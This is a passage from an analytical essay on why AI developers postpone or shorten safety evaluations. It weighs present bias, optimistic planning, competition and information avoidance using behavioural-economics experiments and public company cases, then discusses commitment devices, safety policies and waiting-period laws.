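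Companies often plan in meetings, which may make their plans even more optimistic. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 experiment in which people who estimated a completion time in a group gave more optimistic estimates because they thought more about their own and their teammates' skills.

Suppose a team needs ten weeks to prepare an evaluation but always estimates the remaining work at 60% of the time it will really take, roughly the error of the thesis students. At the start, it expects to finish at the end of week 6. When that date arrives, four weeks of work remain, but the team estimates 2.4 and moves the date to the middle of week 9. It has to move the date at least twice more before it finishes at the end of week 10. These delays occur even though the team works steadily and never gives extra weight to the present.

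The same error can shorten a test. A team with four weeks until launch might allow two weeks for preparation and two for testing. If preparation then takes 3.3 weeks, the testers get about five days. Outsiders who saw only those five days might assume that the developer had planned a short test or started late.

Optimism about next week's workload can lead a team to postpone a test indefinitely. A test might take 10 units of effort this week, but the team expects it to take only 6 next week, when everyone should be less busy. Adding the usual penalty of 3 for a week's delay makes 9, so the team waits. The next week turns out to be just as busy, and the team makes the same mistake again. An outsider who saw only the dates could not distinguish this team from one with a strong present bias.

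Optimism and present bias can also delay a test together when neither would alone. Suppose an optimistic team expects the test to cost 8 next week, so waiting seems to cost 11. If the team has no present bias, it tests now, because testing now costs only 10. A realistic team with a β of 0.89 also tests now, because it discounts the cost of waiting from 13 to 11.6. But a team that is both optimistic and present-biased discounts the cost of waiting from 11 to 9.8, so it waits. Present bias and optimism may often occur together, since a naive person is by definition too optimistic about their own self-control.

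This overlap makes the students' results harder to interpret. Buehler and colleagues recorded when students finished, not how many hours they worked, so some students may have estimated the amount of work correctly but put off starting it. In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier et al. (2008) write that people both underestimate how long a task will take and often leave most of it until the end.

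Deadlines had a strong effect on when students finished. On average, students with deadlines in the first coursework study expected to finish in 5.9 days, had 12.9 days until the deadline, and took 11.0. About four-fifths met the deadline, though most finished later than they had predicted. Similarly, a company that must finish an evaluation before launch may do most of the work just before the launch, whatever it had planned. If it can test after the launch, it has no comparable deadline to limit the delay.

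Among the public cases, optimism fits the delay of xAI's safety framework well. The framework took about twice as long as the company had planned, roughly the same ratio as for the students' coursework. Anthropic's three-day delay could easily be a small planning error too. Optimism less easily explains why OpenAI's fine-tuning tests were missing from several safety reports in a row, unless the company never learned from the earlier models. It might not have, given that the students blamed their delays on one-off events.

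### Avoiding the results

An executive may also put off a test for fear of what it might show. A free test cannot hurt a rational person without present bias if nobody else learns the result and it requires no action, because that person can ignore the result. But developers have often promised to act on bad results.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If a test shows that it is, the company's safety policy requires a delay that costs 30. If the company unknowingly releases a dangerous model, it expects to bear only 10 of the harm, and other people bear the rest. The company's expected cost is 2 if it doesn't test and 6 if it does, even though the test itself is free. A company with no present bias would therefore refuse to test.

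This happens because the policy in the example forbids release only when the company knows a model is dangerous. Under a gate, the company could not release an untested model at all, so it could not avoid the delay by remaining ignorant. The law can also reward ignorance where guilt depends on what a person knew. *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!* (Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2022) cites earlier research on people who avoided information to protect themselves from liability.

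Present bias gives people a different reason to avoid information. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, consider someone who enjoys a product now but may suffer for it later. The person can learn for free how harmful the product is, but may choose ignorance to control their own later behaviour.

For example, suppose that launching a risky feature next week would bring a developer an immediate benefit of 4. The feature will later cost it either 5 or 12, with equal probability, and its β is 0.6. Launching is a mistake either way, because even the smaller cost is more than 4. Next week, a developer that has not run a test will expect a cost of 8.5 and count it as 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.1, which is more than the benefit, so it will not launch. But if a test shows that the cost is 5, the developer will count it as only 3 and launch. A developer that foresees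 this is better off without the test.

Carrillo and Mariotti show that such ignorance can leave the person better off at every stage than learning everything would. Choosing it requires some sophistication, because a naive developer would not expect to be tempted. But the theory does not explain why developers would release models with too little testing, which is what critics of AI companies complain about. In the theory, people remain ignorant so that fear will keep them from doing something harmful, so a developer of this kind would refuse to test and would also hold back the model.

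The critics' description better fits people who want an excuse to go ahead. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of people ignored free information about calories. Those most at risk ate significantly more as a result. In the model behind the experiment, present-biased people avoid the information because they would feel guilty if they knew how much they were harming their later selves.

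Many people also avoid learning how their choices affect others, even without present bias. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they all knew that taking the $6 would reduce another person's payment from $5 to $1, 74% chose the $5. In another version, a coin toss had decided whether taking the $6 would hurt or help the other person, and participants could find out by clicking a button. About half did not click. In the cases where taking the $6 would hurt the other person, only 37% chose the $5.

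Some participants might have remained ignorant because they were too lazy to click. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) therefore repeated the experiment with folders. Participants opened one folder to learn the other person's payment or a different one to remain ignorant, so both choices took the same effort. Just over half still chose ignorance, and all of them took the $6. When the other person stood to lose, 78% of participants chose the $5 if everyone knew the payments, but only 22% did if they could remain ignorant. Only 27 of the 54 students made these choices, so the exact figures are uncertain.

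*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a much larger review, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type and found a smaller effect. 40% of participants avoided the information, and the share of unselfish choices was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid it than when they received it automatically. The effect on behaviour is moderate, but it shows that many people who would help others if they knew the facts prefer not to learn them.

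Pressure to act quickly makes people more likely to avoid information. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse gave some participants eight seconds to choose and others as long as they liked. Those with eight seconds were significantly more likely to leave the other person's payment hidden. When everyone could see all the payments, there was no clear sign that time pressure made people more selfish.

Jarke-Neuert and Lohse first suspected that people were using lack of time as a moral excuse to remain ignorant. In a follow-up experiment, they hid the participants' own payments instead, which removed the need for such an excuse, but people in a hurry still avoided the information. They seemed to be avoiding a difficult decision that they had no time to think through. If executives behave the same way, a close race could leave less time to produce safety results and also make executives less willing to look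 at them.

None of these experiments involved a company, and a developer cannot ignore a fault in its model as easily as a participant can choose not to press a button. Its own staff, customers or outside researchers may discover the fault after release, when it is more embarrassing. A company that expected this would have a strong reason to find the fault first. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad results it had found, so it does not avoid all unwelcome information.

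Avoidance is more plausible for the fine-tuning tests missing from OpenAI's reports. These tests are designed to find the worst a model can do, so they are especially likely to produce a result that requires action. However, OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss, so expense may explain just as well why the others are missing.

An executive who does not want to know a test's result can usually postpone the test instead of cancelling it. Postponing it avoids the result for the time being and is easier to defend to colleagues who want the test to go ahead. It may also be easier for the executive to accept, since they can go on believing that they intend to run the test. Repeated delays for this reason would look almost exactly like delays caused by present bias.

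## How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a developer plans to start an evaluation on March 1, moves it to March 8, then to March 15, and starts on March 22. Either present bias or competition can produce these dates.

In the first version, the developer is the naive one from the earlier example, with a β of 0.6, a test that costs 10 and delays that cost 3 a week. It postpones the test three times. By March 22, any further delay would hold up the launch and cost 8 a week, so the developer runs the test.

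In the second version, the developer has no present bias. In each of the first three weeks, a rival unexpectedly launches a model and the developer needs its staff and chips to respond, so testing that week costs 20 instead of 10. Each time, the developer expects the next week to be quiet. Waiting therefore seems to cost only 13, so it waits. On March 22 no rival launches anything, and the developer tests.

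Outsiders rarely know how often rivals disrupt a developer's work or how much each disruption costs, so they can't easily dismiss three surprises in a row as a poor excuse. If rivals launch in one week out of five, the chance of three such weeks in a row is only 0.8%. But the same dates are much more likely if disruptions come in four weeks out of five and raise the cost of a test to 40. An unbiased developer then expects waiting to cost 25 in total, allowing for further disruptions, so it waits for a quiet week and postpones the test at least three times in 51% of cases.

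### What completion dates reveal

Heidhues and Strack (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*. They imagine an analyst who knows exactly how likely a person is to complete a task on each day before a deadline, but not how burdensome the task is on any given day. The burden varies at random, with the same odds every day.

Whatever their β, people in this situation become more likely to act as the deadline approaches, or at least no less likely, because fewer chances of an easy day remain. Finishing at the last minute therefore doesn't prove present bias. For any β and δ, and any pattern in which the chance of acting never falls as the deadline approaches, some set of odds for how burdensome the task is each day explains the pattern perfectly. The proof covers people who are fully naive or fully sophisticated. If the odds could also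 change from day to day, they could explain any pattern of completion.

In one example, a parking fine is due within 30 days. One person has no present bias (β = 1) and another does (β = 0.8), and the hassle of paying varies somewhat differently for each. If they have not yet paid, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 0.5%. An analyst could hardly tell them apart even with data on a great many fines.

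Economists often deal with this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of the unseen costs, but the assumption can determine the answer. Heidhues and Strack simulated an unbiased person with five chances to complete a task. They then estimated β using the correct average and spread of the payoffs but the wrong shape. The estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, so an analyst who made this mistake would have found a substantial bias in someone who had none.

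A gated evaluation before a fixed launch date resembles the parking fine, because delaying it may do no harm until the deadline. The proof does not directly cover an evaluation whose delay does damage every week, but the March example shows that the same difficulty arises there. Heidhues and Strack add that present bias may still be a major reason people finish late, but that the dates cannot establish this.

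### Changes of plan and new information

A record of the developer's plans would help more, because it would distinguish developer A, which meant to run its test, from developer B, which never wanted to. It still would not distinguish A from an unbiased developer that dropped its plan after learning something new.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that new information can explain why people change their plans. They discuss a well-known experiment in which about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did on the day. They show that people with no bias could produce the same figures, which economists usually read as a loss of self-control. In their example, each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full on the day that they strongly prefer the healthy snack, and otherwise slightly prefers the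 unhealthy one. Someone who does not yet know how they will feel sensibly plans on the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one would be so unpleasant if they were full, and then switches 80% of the time.

A developer could behave the same way. Suppose it schedules a costly test for each of ten models. In nine cases out of ten, early signs suggest that the model is harmless, and the test is worth −1 to the developer. In the other case they suggest serious danger, and the test is worth 10. The average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, so the developer is right to plan the test for every model and to drop it when the early signs suggest the model is harmless. This is one possible reason OpenAI reported a fine-tuning test for gpt-oss but not for several other models.

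Strack and Taubinsky prove that when there are only two options, such as testing and not testing, a record of plans and later choices rules out consistent preferences only if the person reverses the plan every time. A developer that kept to its plan even occasionally could therefore have consistent preferences. But an explanation can be possible and still implausible. A company that dropped nine tests out of ten, and could not say what reassuring news it had received, would deserve suspicion.

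The same argument weakens some of the evidence for present bias in individuals. Participants in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment knew how tedious the tasks were, but they could learn during the intervening week how busy they would be. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that those data are compatible with any β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of individual estimates. The figure of 0.89 therefore depends on assumptions about what people learned and when.

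### What each explanation predicts

Dates and changes of plan are not enough to tell the explanations apart, so an investigator has to look at other behaviour. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Explanation | Was the plan sincere? | Does the company seek to bind itself alone? | Do delays follow rivals' releases? | Do tasks harmless to others slip too? | What does a firm deadline change? |
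|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Yes | Only if it foresees the bias | Not mainly | Yes, if they cost now and pay later | Ends repeated delay |
| Disregard of external harm | No | No, except for show | No | No | The company does the minimum |
| Competition | Yes, if it expected a slower race | Rarely | Yes | Only if they use the same staff or chips | Helps most if it binds rivals too |
| Optimistic planning | Yes | No, it sees no need | No | Yes | Work finishes sooner, perhaps in a rush |
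| Rational delay | Yes, unless circumstances changed | No, it wants flexibility | Only if they bring relevant news | Yes, if equally uncertain | May force a test too early |
| Avoided information | Doubtful | No | No | Only if the results may be unwelcome | Produces a result, or a test designed to find little |

The best way to separate present bias from disregard of external harm is to check whether the developer also postpones tasks whose delay doesn't harm outsiders. If its evaluations are late but it tidies its code, updates its accounts and reviews its staff on time, it probably cares less about the evaluations. If all of these are late, disregard of harm to outsiders is unlikely to be the whole reason. The comparison works only if the other tasks, like evaluations, are unpleasant now and useful later, and no customer or auditor is waiting for them.

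Optimistic planning is harder to distinguish from present bias because the two have the same entries in most columns. An optimistic team starts on the planned day and finds that the work takes longer than expected, while a present-biased team starts late. Release dates do not show which of these happened.

A rival's launch may also make a present-biased company more eager to release its own model, so the company could be present-biased even if its delays tend to coincide with rivals' launches. Delays that continue when rivals aren't launching models are more informative, because competition is then a weaker explanation.

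### The public cases

The next table applies these tests to the cases described above. It leaves out the column on harmless tasks because nobody has published anything about such tasks at any of these companies.

| Case | Sincere plan for an earlier or longer test | Company bound itself | Close to a rival's release | Firm deadline | Most plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's short tests of GPT-4o and o3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The launch | Competition, low concern, a late start |
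| OpenAI's missing fine-tuning tests | Promised, sincerity unknown | By a promise, penalty unknown | Unknown | None known | Cost, avoidance, present bias |
| xAI's late safety framework | Promised, sincerity unknown | By a public date, without a known penalty | Unknown | Its own, which it missed | Optimism, low concern, present bias |
| Anthropic's three-day delay | Yes | By its own policy | Unknown | Its own, which it missed | Optimism, rational delay |
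| OpenAI's evaluations on hold in August 2026 | Yes | By new security rules | Unknown | None known | Rational delay |

There is good evidence of a sincere plan only for Anthropic's three-day delay and OpenAI's security hold, and both have good explanations that don't involve bias. Present bias is a serious possible explanation for the fine-tuning tests and xAI's framework, but the evidence doesn't favour it over other explanations in either case. The fifth premise, that no other explanation fits the record as well, therefore fails on the public evidence, though better records could change that.

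### Leaders who ask for rules

Leaders of AI companies have asked governments to slow down the whole industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), one criticism was that the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

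Competition explains this behaviour better than present bias does, although it resembles a smoker asking a friend to hide the cigarettes. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a rule that makes both developers test raises each one's payoff from 3 to 6, whereas a developer that binds only itself lowers its payoff from 3 to 1. An unbiased developer would therefore ask for the rule and refuse to act alone. Developer A, which has present bias, gains from being held to its own plan even if no other developer is bound.

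The companies' public statements also point towards competition. Amodei argued in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither gave a company's difficulty in keeping to its own plans as a reason. But companies may be unwilling to admit such a difficulty, and a present-biased company might want a law because it could not waive it when an evaluation was due.

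A company's request for rules can also serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that the company was preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may welcome rules that keep every company in its current position. One check is to compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private.

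A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered even the bill's compromise unacceptable. New ideas take time to draft, so the gap between the essay and the bill is weak evidence of insincerity. A later draft that still omitted the pacing ideas would be stronger evidence.

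### Companies that bind themselves

A company's decision to restrict only itself is stronger evidence of present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe commitment devices as the "smoking guns" that researchers look for, because a person with consistent preferences has no reason to remove their own future options. But a company may also restrict itself to impress regulators, customers or recruits.

Anthropic's measures of November 2026 are the obvious candidates for commitment devices. The six-week delay in pretraining required an immediate sacrifice, which a present-biased company finds hard, but it did not restrict any later choice, so it is not really a commitment device. The 14-day wait before using a new model for research comes closer, because it applies to models that do not exist yet. Amodei called the wait an experiment that might grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model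 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). An experiment can also end early, and a company that could drop the rule without penalty whenever it was tempted to would gain little self-control from it.

The wait is also short, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed it as hopelessly inadequate to the danger. A restriction that demands little of a company is weak evidence of any motive, since the company might adopt it for a small gain in reputation. Constantin reports a more demanding step, the transfer of more than 100 further staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities. Moving staff is harder to reverse than a waiting period and makes it easier to do future safety work on time. The transfer is consistent with a sophisticated company, but also with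 an unbiased one that had come to think the danger was greater.

Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Either way, Anthropic can benefit from restricting itself even if it has no self-control problem.

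Competition can even make it sensible for a company to commit to testing on its own. In the earlier example based on Choi and colleagues' model, the first company to launch keeps 70% of the market. If one company visibly commits to testing, the other gets 40 by testing and 36 by launching, so it tests too. Each then gets 40, instead of the 30 it would get if both raced. If the first to launch keeps 80%, the rival gets 44 by launching alone, and the company that committed gets 16. A unilateral rule may therefore show only that a company expects its rivals to follow.

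Knowing whether a company would keep its commitment secret would help to separate these motives. A company that wanted only to control itself would be satisfied with a private arrangement, such as giving its head of safety a veto over launches that is hard to overrule. To impress or lead others, it would have to publish the arrangement. But publicity can also make a promise binding. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the delay was just a natural break between training runs under a new name. Another replied that the announcement was so public that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were fake.

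A company without such arrangements could still be present-biased, since a naive company would see no need for them. Heidhues and Strack also found that, in their model with random daily costs, even a sophisticated and biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because it leaves fewer days on which the cost might be low. Strack and Taubinsky warn that uncertainty makes people value flexibility, which hides their wish for self-control, and that some people accept commitments by mistake.

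### Records that would decide

The most useful record would be a dated internal schedule with all its earlier versions. It would show when the developer first planned each evaluation, how often the date moved and whether work had begun. An investigator could judge whether the developer meant to run an evaluation by checking whether it had reserved staff and chips. Developer B might announce an evaluation but would have little reason to set aside expensive computing power for it.

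The team should also write down, before each date, how many hours of work remain and how likely it is to start on time. If it starts on time but needs 50 hours instead of the 30 it forecast, it was too optimistic about the work. If it estimates the hours accurately but repeatedly starts later than it predicted, naive present bias becomes more likely, unless something else took up the time.

A team's reasons for a delay are worth recording at the time, because people can easily invent better ones afterwards. The record is more useful if it names the event the team is waiting for. If a team postpones a test until the final checkpoint arrives, and starts the test then, it probably gave its real reason. If the checkpoint arrives and the team finds a new reason to wait, and later another, it seems more likely to be procrastinating or avoiding the result.

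Investigators could then compare launches that had a rival's release nearby with launches that did not, but they would need a fair number of launches. Suppose tests slipped before five of six launches with a rival's release nearby and two of six without. Even if competition had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

Strack and Taubinsky suggest a more direct measure, pricing the choice in something whose value is unlikely to change between planning and the day of the test. A developer could ask the team, once when planning and again on the day, how much of next year's budget it would give up to keep a test on its date. Suppose the test takes work worth 10 and brings the developer a later benefit of 15. When planning, the team would offer the difference, 5. On the day, news might raise or lower an unbiased team's offer, but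 the average over many tests would stay at 5. With a β of 0.89, today's work would count as 10/0.89 = 11.2 of next year's budget, so the average offer would fall to 3.8. Over-optimism about the work could also make the offer fall, which is another reason to record forecasts.

Collecting enough data of this kind may take years, even if the data are good. Heidhues and Strack consider an analyst who also knows, at every stage, how much a person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. In their example, data from five stages were compatible with any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even when the analyst knew δ. Data from twenty stages gave a precise answer. A developer that releases a few major models a year would reach twenty sooner if it included smaller evaluations and routine safety work.

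Outsiders may soon be able to collect such records. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September, whose job includes checking whether the company follows its safety commitments. They could keep a copy of the schedule and note each change as it happens. Their presence might also reduce the delays they are measuring, because a team that has to explain every postponement to an outsider has an immediate reason to start on time.

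## Commitments and laws that could prevent postponement

A company that expects to put off its safety evaluations can make delay harder in advance. It can use what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises a choice someone expects to be tempted by. Governments can also penalise delay, whether or not the company wants them to.

### Making a plan hard to change

In Laibson's 1997 model, people keep part of their wealth in an asset that takes time to sell. They receive the money one period after they start the sale, so they can't sell the asset to give in to today's temptation to spend. In 1994, more than two-thirds of American households' domestic assets, including pensions and homes, were hard to sell quickly.

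A developer could similarly protect its test dates by requiring a week's notice for any change. Suppose again that a test costs 10, each week of delay costs 3 and β is 0.6. On the test date, the developer would rather wait, because testing immediately counts as 10 and testing a week later counts as 0.6 × 13 = 7.8. But the rule makes it decide a week earlier, when testing on time counts as 0.6 × 10 = 6 and testing a week late counts as 7.8, so it keeps the date.

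The executives who made the rule can also repeal it. A contract with an outsider could hold the company to its plan, but Laibson gives two reasons why such contracts may fail. First, the parties can renegotiate later. Suppose a developer promises to pay an auditor 5 if it misses the test date. On the day, waiting counts as 7.8 + 5 = 12.8, so the developer should test. Instead, it can offer the auditor 1 to waive the payment. Waiting then counts as 8.8, so the developer prefers to wait, and the auditor gains too because it would have received nothing if the developer had tested.

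The second reason is that American courts enforce payments that compensate for a likely loss, but not penalties meant to deter. The auditor in the example loses nothing when the developer is late, but outside testers lose income if they have kept staff free for a test that the developer cancels. Courts would be more likely to enforce a cancellation fee that covered this loss. The developer would then pay immediately for postponing, though the fee would probably be small compared with a week's sales.

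A regulator is harder to buy off, but a fine for lateness can punish a developer that had a good reason to wait. *Incentives for procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies how to set incentives for someone whose task is more burdensome on some days than on others. Waiting is efficient when the burden is high. If the person setting the incentives knows how likely each level of burden is, they can always get the procrastinator to do the task at the best time. If only the procrastinator knows, this is often impossible, and the best available scheme typically increases the penalty for delay over time.

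Suppose a regulator charges 1 for the first week of delay, 4 for the second and 8 for the third. A developer with a β of 0.6 still waits in the first week, because it discounts the later cost of 14 to 8.4, which is less than the cost of testing now. A week later, the cost of waiting again is 17, which it discounts to 10.2. That is more than the cost of testing now, so it tests. If a rival's launch had raised the cost of testing in the first week to 20, waiting would have been sensible, and the developer would have paid only 1 for it. A flat charge of 4 a week would have stopped the procrastination in the first week, but the developer would also have paid 4 for the sensible delay.

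*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this trade-off for savers who are tempted to overspend but may also discover a good reason to spend that no rule could have anticipated. Under certain conditions on how their spending needs vary, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave people free to save more. The equivalent for safety evaluations would be a latest starting date and a minimum length, with developers free to start earlier or test for longer.

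How strict the date should be depends on how often good reasons for delay arise. Suppose a test costs 10 in a quiet week and 20 in a disrupted one, each week of delay costs 3, and one week in five is disrupted. The expected cost is 12 for a developer with a fixed date and 10.75 for an unbiased developer that can wait for a quiet week. Flexibility therefore saves 1.25, less than the cost of one week of needless delay. If instead four weeks in five are disrupted and a test in a disrupted week costs 40, the expected cost is 34 with a fixed date and 22 with waiting. Flexibility then saves 12, which equals the cost of four weeks of needless delay.

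### Few people choose to be bound

People who don't foresee their own present bias see no need for a commitment. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) collects several experiments in which people could choose to restrict themselves.

| Offer | Share who accepted | Effect on everyone who received the offer |
|---|---|---|
| A savings account locked until a chosen date or amount | 28% | Savings 81% higher after a year |
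| A deposit that smokers lost if they failed a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 3 percentage points more quit |
| A contract that halved workers' pay if they missed a target | 35% of the time | Output about 2% higher |

Commitment is more popular when it costs nothing. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 48 of 80 people accepted it for free.

People who accept a commitment may choose one that is too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) offered people in the Philippines a savings contract with a penalty they set themselves. Of those who signed up, 55% broke the contract and had to pay the penalty.

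The same could happen to a developer that only partly foresees its bias. Suppose its β is 0.6 but it expects 0.7 in future. It thinks a penalty of 2 for each week of delay will be enough, because 0.7 × 15 is 10.5, more than the test's cost of 10. On the day, waiting counts as only 0.6 × 15 = 9, which is less than 10, so it waits and pays the penalty, and it does the same the next week. After ten weeks it has lost 30 from the delay and another 20 in penalties.

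An outsider may choose a better penalty. Laibson cites a study in which people's average β was 0.82, but they guessed 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves. A board member or an auditor might therefore see that a safety team is likely to be late when the team does not.

Employers and universities often impose deadlines, although few workers or students ask for them. Laibson suggests that people choose an employer by how satisfied its workers are, without having to predict their own behaviour. Employers whose discipline helps their workers then attract more people. This process fails when the consequences come much later or people have little information about others' experience. Both are true of safety evaluations, because customers choosing between AI models can't see which disasters each developer has avoided. Laibson thinks governments should do more where private institutions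 do not provide useful discipline.

### Promises about future models

People find it easier to accept a burden that starts later. In Save More Tomorrow, a pension plan designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree to save part of their future pay rises. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

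Developers' safety policies also impose their burden later, because they require new safeguards only once a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, when language models were still mostly chatbots and the strictest safeguards seemed several model generations away. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an "internal forcing function" meant to make staff treat safeguards as launch requirements.

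In the Save More Tomorrow pension plan, the higher contributions continue unless an employee acts to stop them, and most employees do nothing. At an AI developer, by contrast, executives have to decide that a model has crossed a threshold and then pay for the safeguards, and they can also rewrite the policy.

Anthropic kept its commitment the first time doing so was expensive. In May 2025, it introduced stronger protections against theft and against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy gave it a reason to develop better classifiers, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

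OpenAI had loosened its own promise a month earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the day before o3's release, said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

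Anthropic already had an exception of this kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended the exception to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

These exceptions make sense if competition is the main problem, since a developer that holds back alone may only lose its place to a less careful one. But they also give a present-biased executive a respectable excuse to postpone evaluations. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps, because it makes using the excuse immediately embarrassing.

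In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It gave three reasons. First, its tests had become ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests but this did not prove they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements, such as stopping theft by the most capable state hackers.

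Williams and Freund also see a problem with the incentives under the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive can lead a company to avoid running a test. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but came to think that admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

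Competition and new information explain Anthropic's revision of its policy better than present bias does. Anthropic had learned that the tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, and it revised the policy before reaching the highest levels. But its models were approaching the thresholds, which is when present bias would tempt it to make such a revision. That bias may have made the arguments about competition and new information more persuasive inside the company.

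Whatever the reason, the policy could not bind Anthropic to a promise its leaders no longer wanted to keep. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July, though these are not necessarily weaker.

The revised policy may still be better at preventing postponement in one respect. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it is late. Under the old system, the company itself judged whether a threshold had been crossed. The new safety goals are public but not binding. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for those goals, which would have made it harder to run short of testers later.

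### Waiting periods

Unlike these policies, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research doesn't depend on a test result. Amodei wants a law that requires every frontier developer to wait longer. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. He would let an agency extend the wait.

A waiting period can encourage testing without requiring it, because it removes the reward for skipping a test. In the earlier example, a launch was worth 30 today and 8 less for each week of delay, so a developer with a β of 0.6 preferred a short test or no test to a full one.

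Suppose a law forbids any launch for a week after training, so waiting for the full test no longer loses any sales. When it chooses, the developer values the full test, which costs 10, at −10 + 0.6 × 22 = 3.2. The short test costs 4 but misses faults that cause damage of 16, so it is worth −4 + 0.6 × (22 − 16) = −0.4. Launching next week and running the full test the week after is worth 0. The developer therefore runs the full test immediately, despite its bias.

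Anthropic's rule has this effect only on the use of a model for research, since it does not restrict releases. Its 14-day wait is also short, with only ten working days, half of what the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A 60-day wait would allow about twice the code's period.

Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, waiting 14 days for each would delay the disaster by only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless rivals must too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Competition would produce the same gap, because a long wait puts a company at a greater disadvantage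 if its rivals are still using their newest models.

Two forecasts suggest that neither wait would slow AI much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects the 60-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the 14-day wait to delay it by about two weeks. The two forecasts are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model built by Lifland's group.

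These figures are less relevant to the postponement of evaluations than to the speed of AI progress. A wait that hardly delays superintelligence could still give testers enough time to finish if the developer lets them start on the first day.

A company that found a long wait too difficult to adopt today could promise to wait 14 days for its next model, 30 for the one after that and 60 for the third. This would resemble the pension plan more closely than Anthropic's open-ended experiment does, especially if the increases took effect automatically.

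annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a law with a similar schedule, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Before using a new checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing, a developer would have to file its hash with an auditor and wait. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so the developer could not test one version and then use another. It could continue to train the model during the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let it use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

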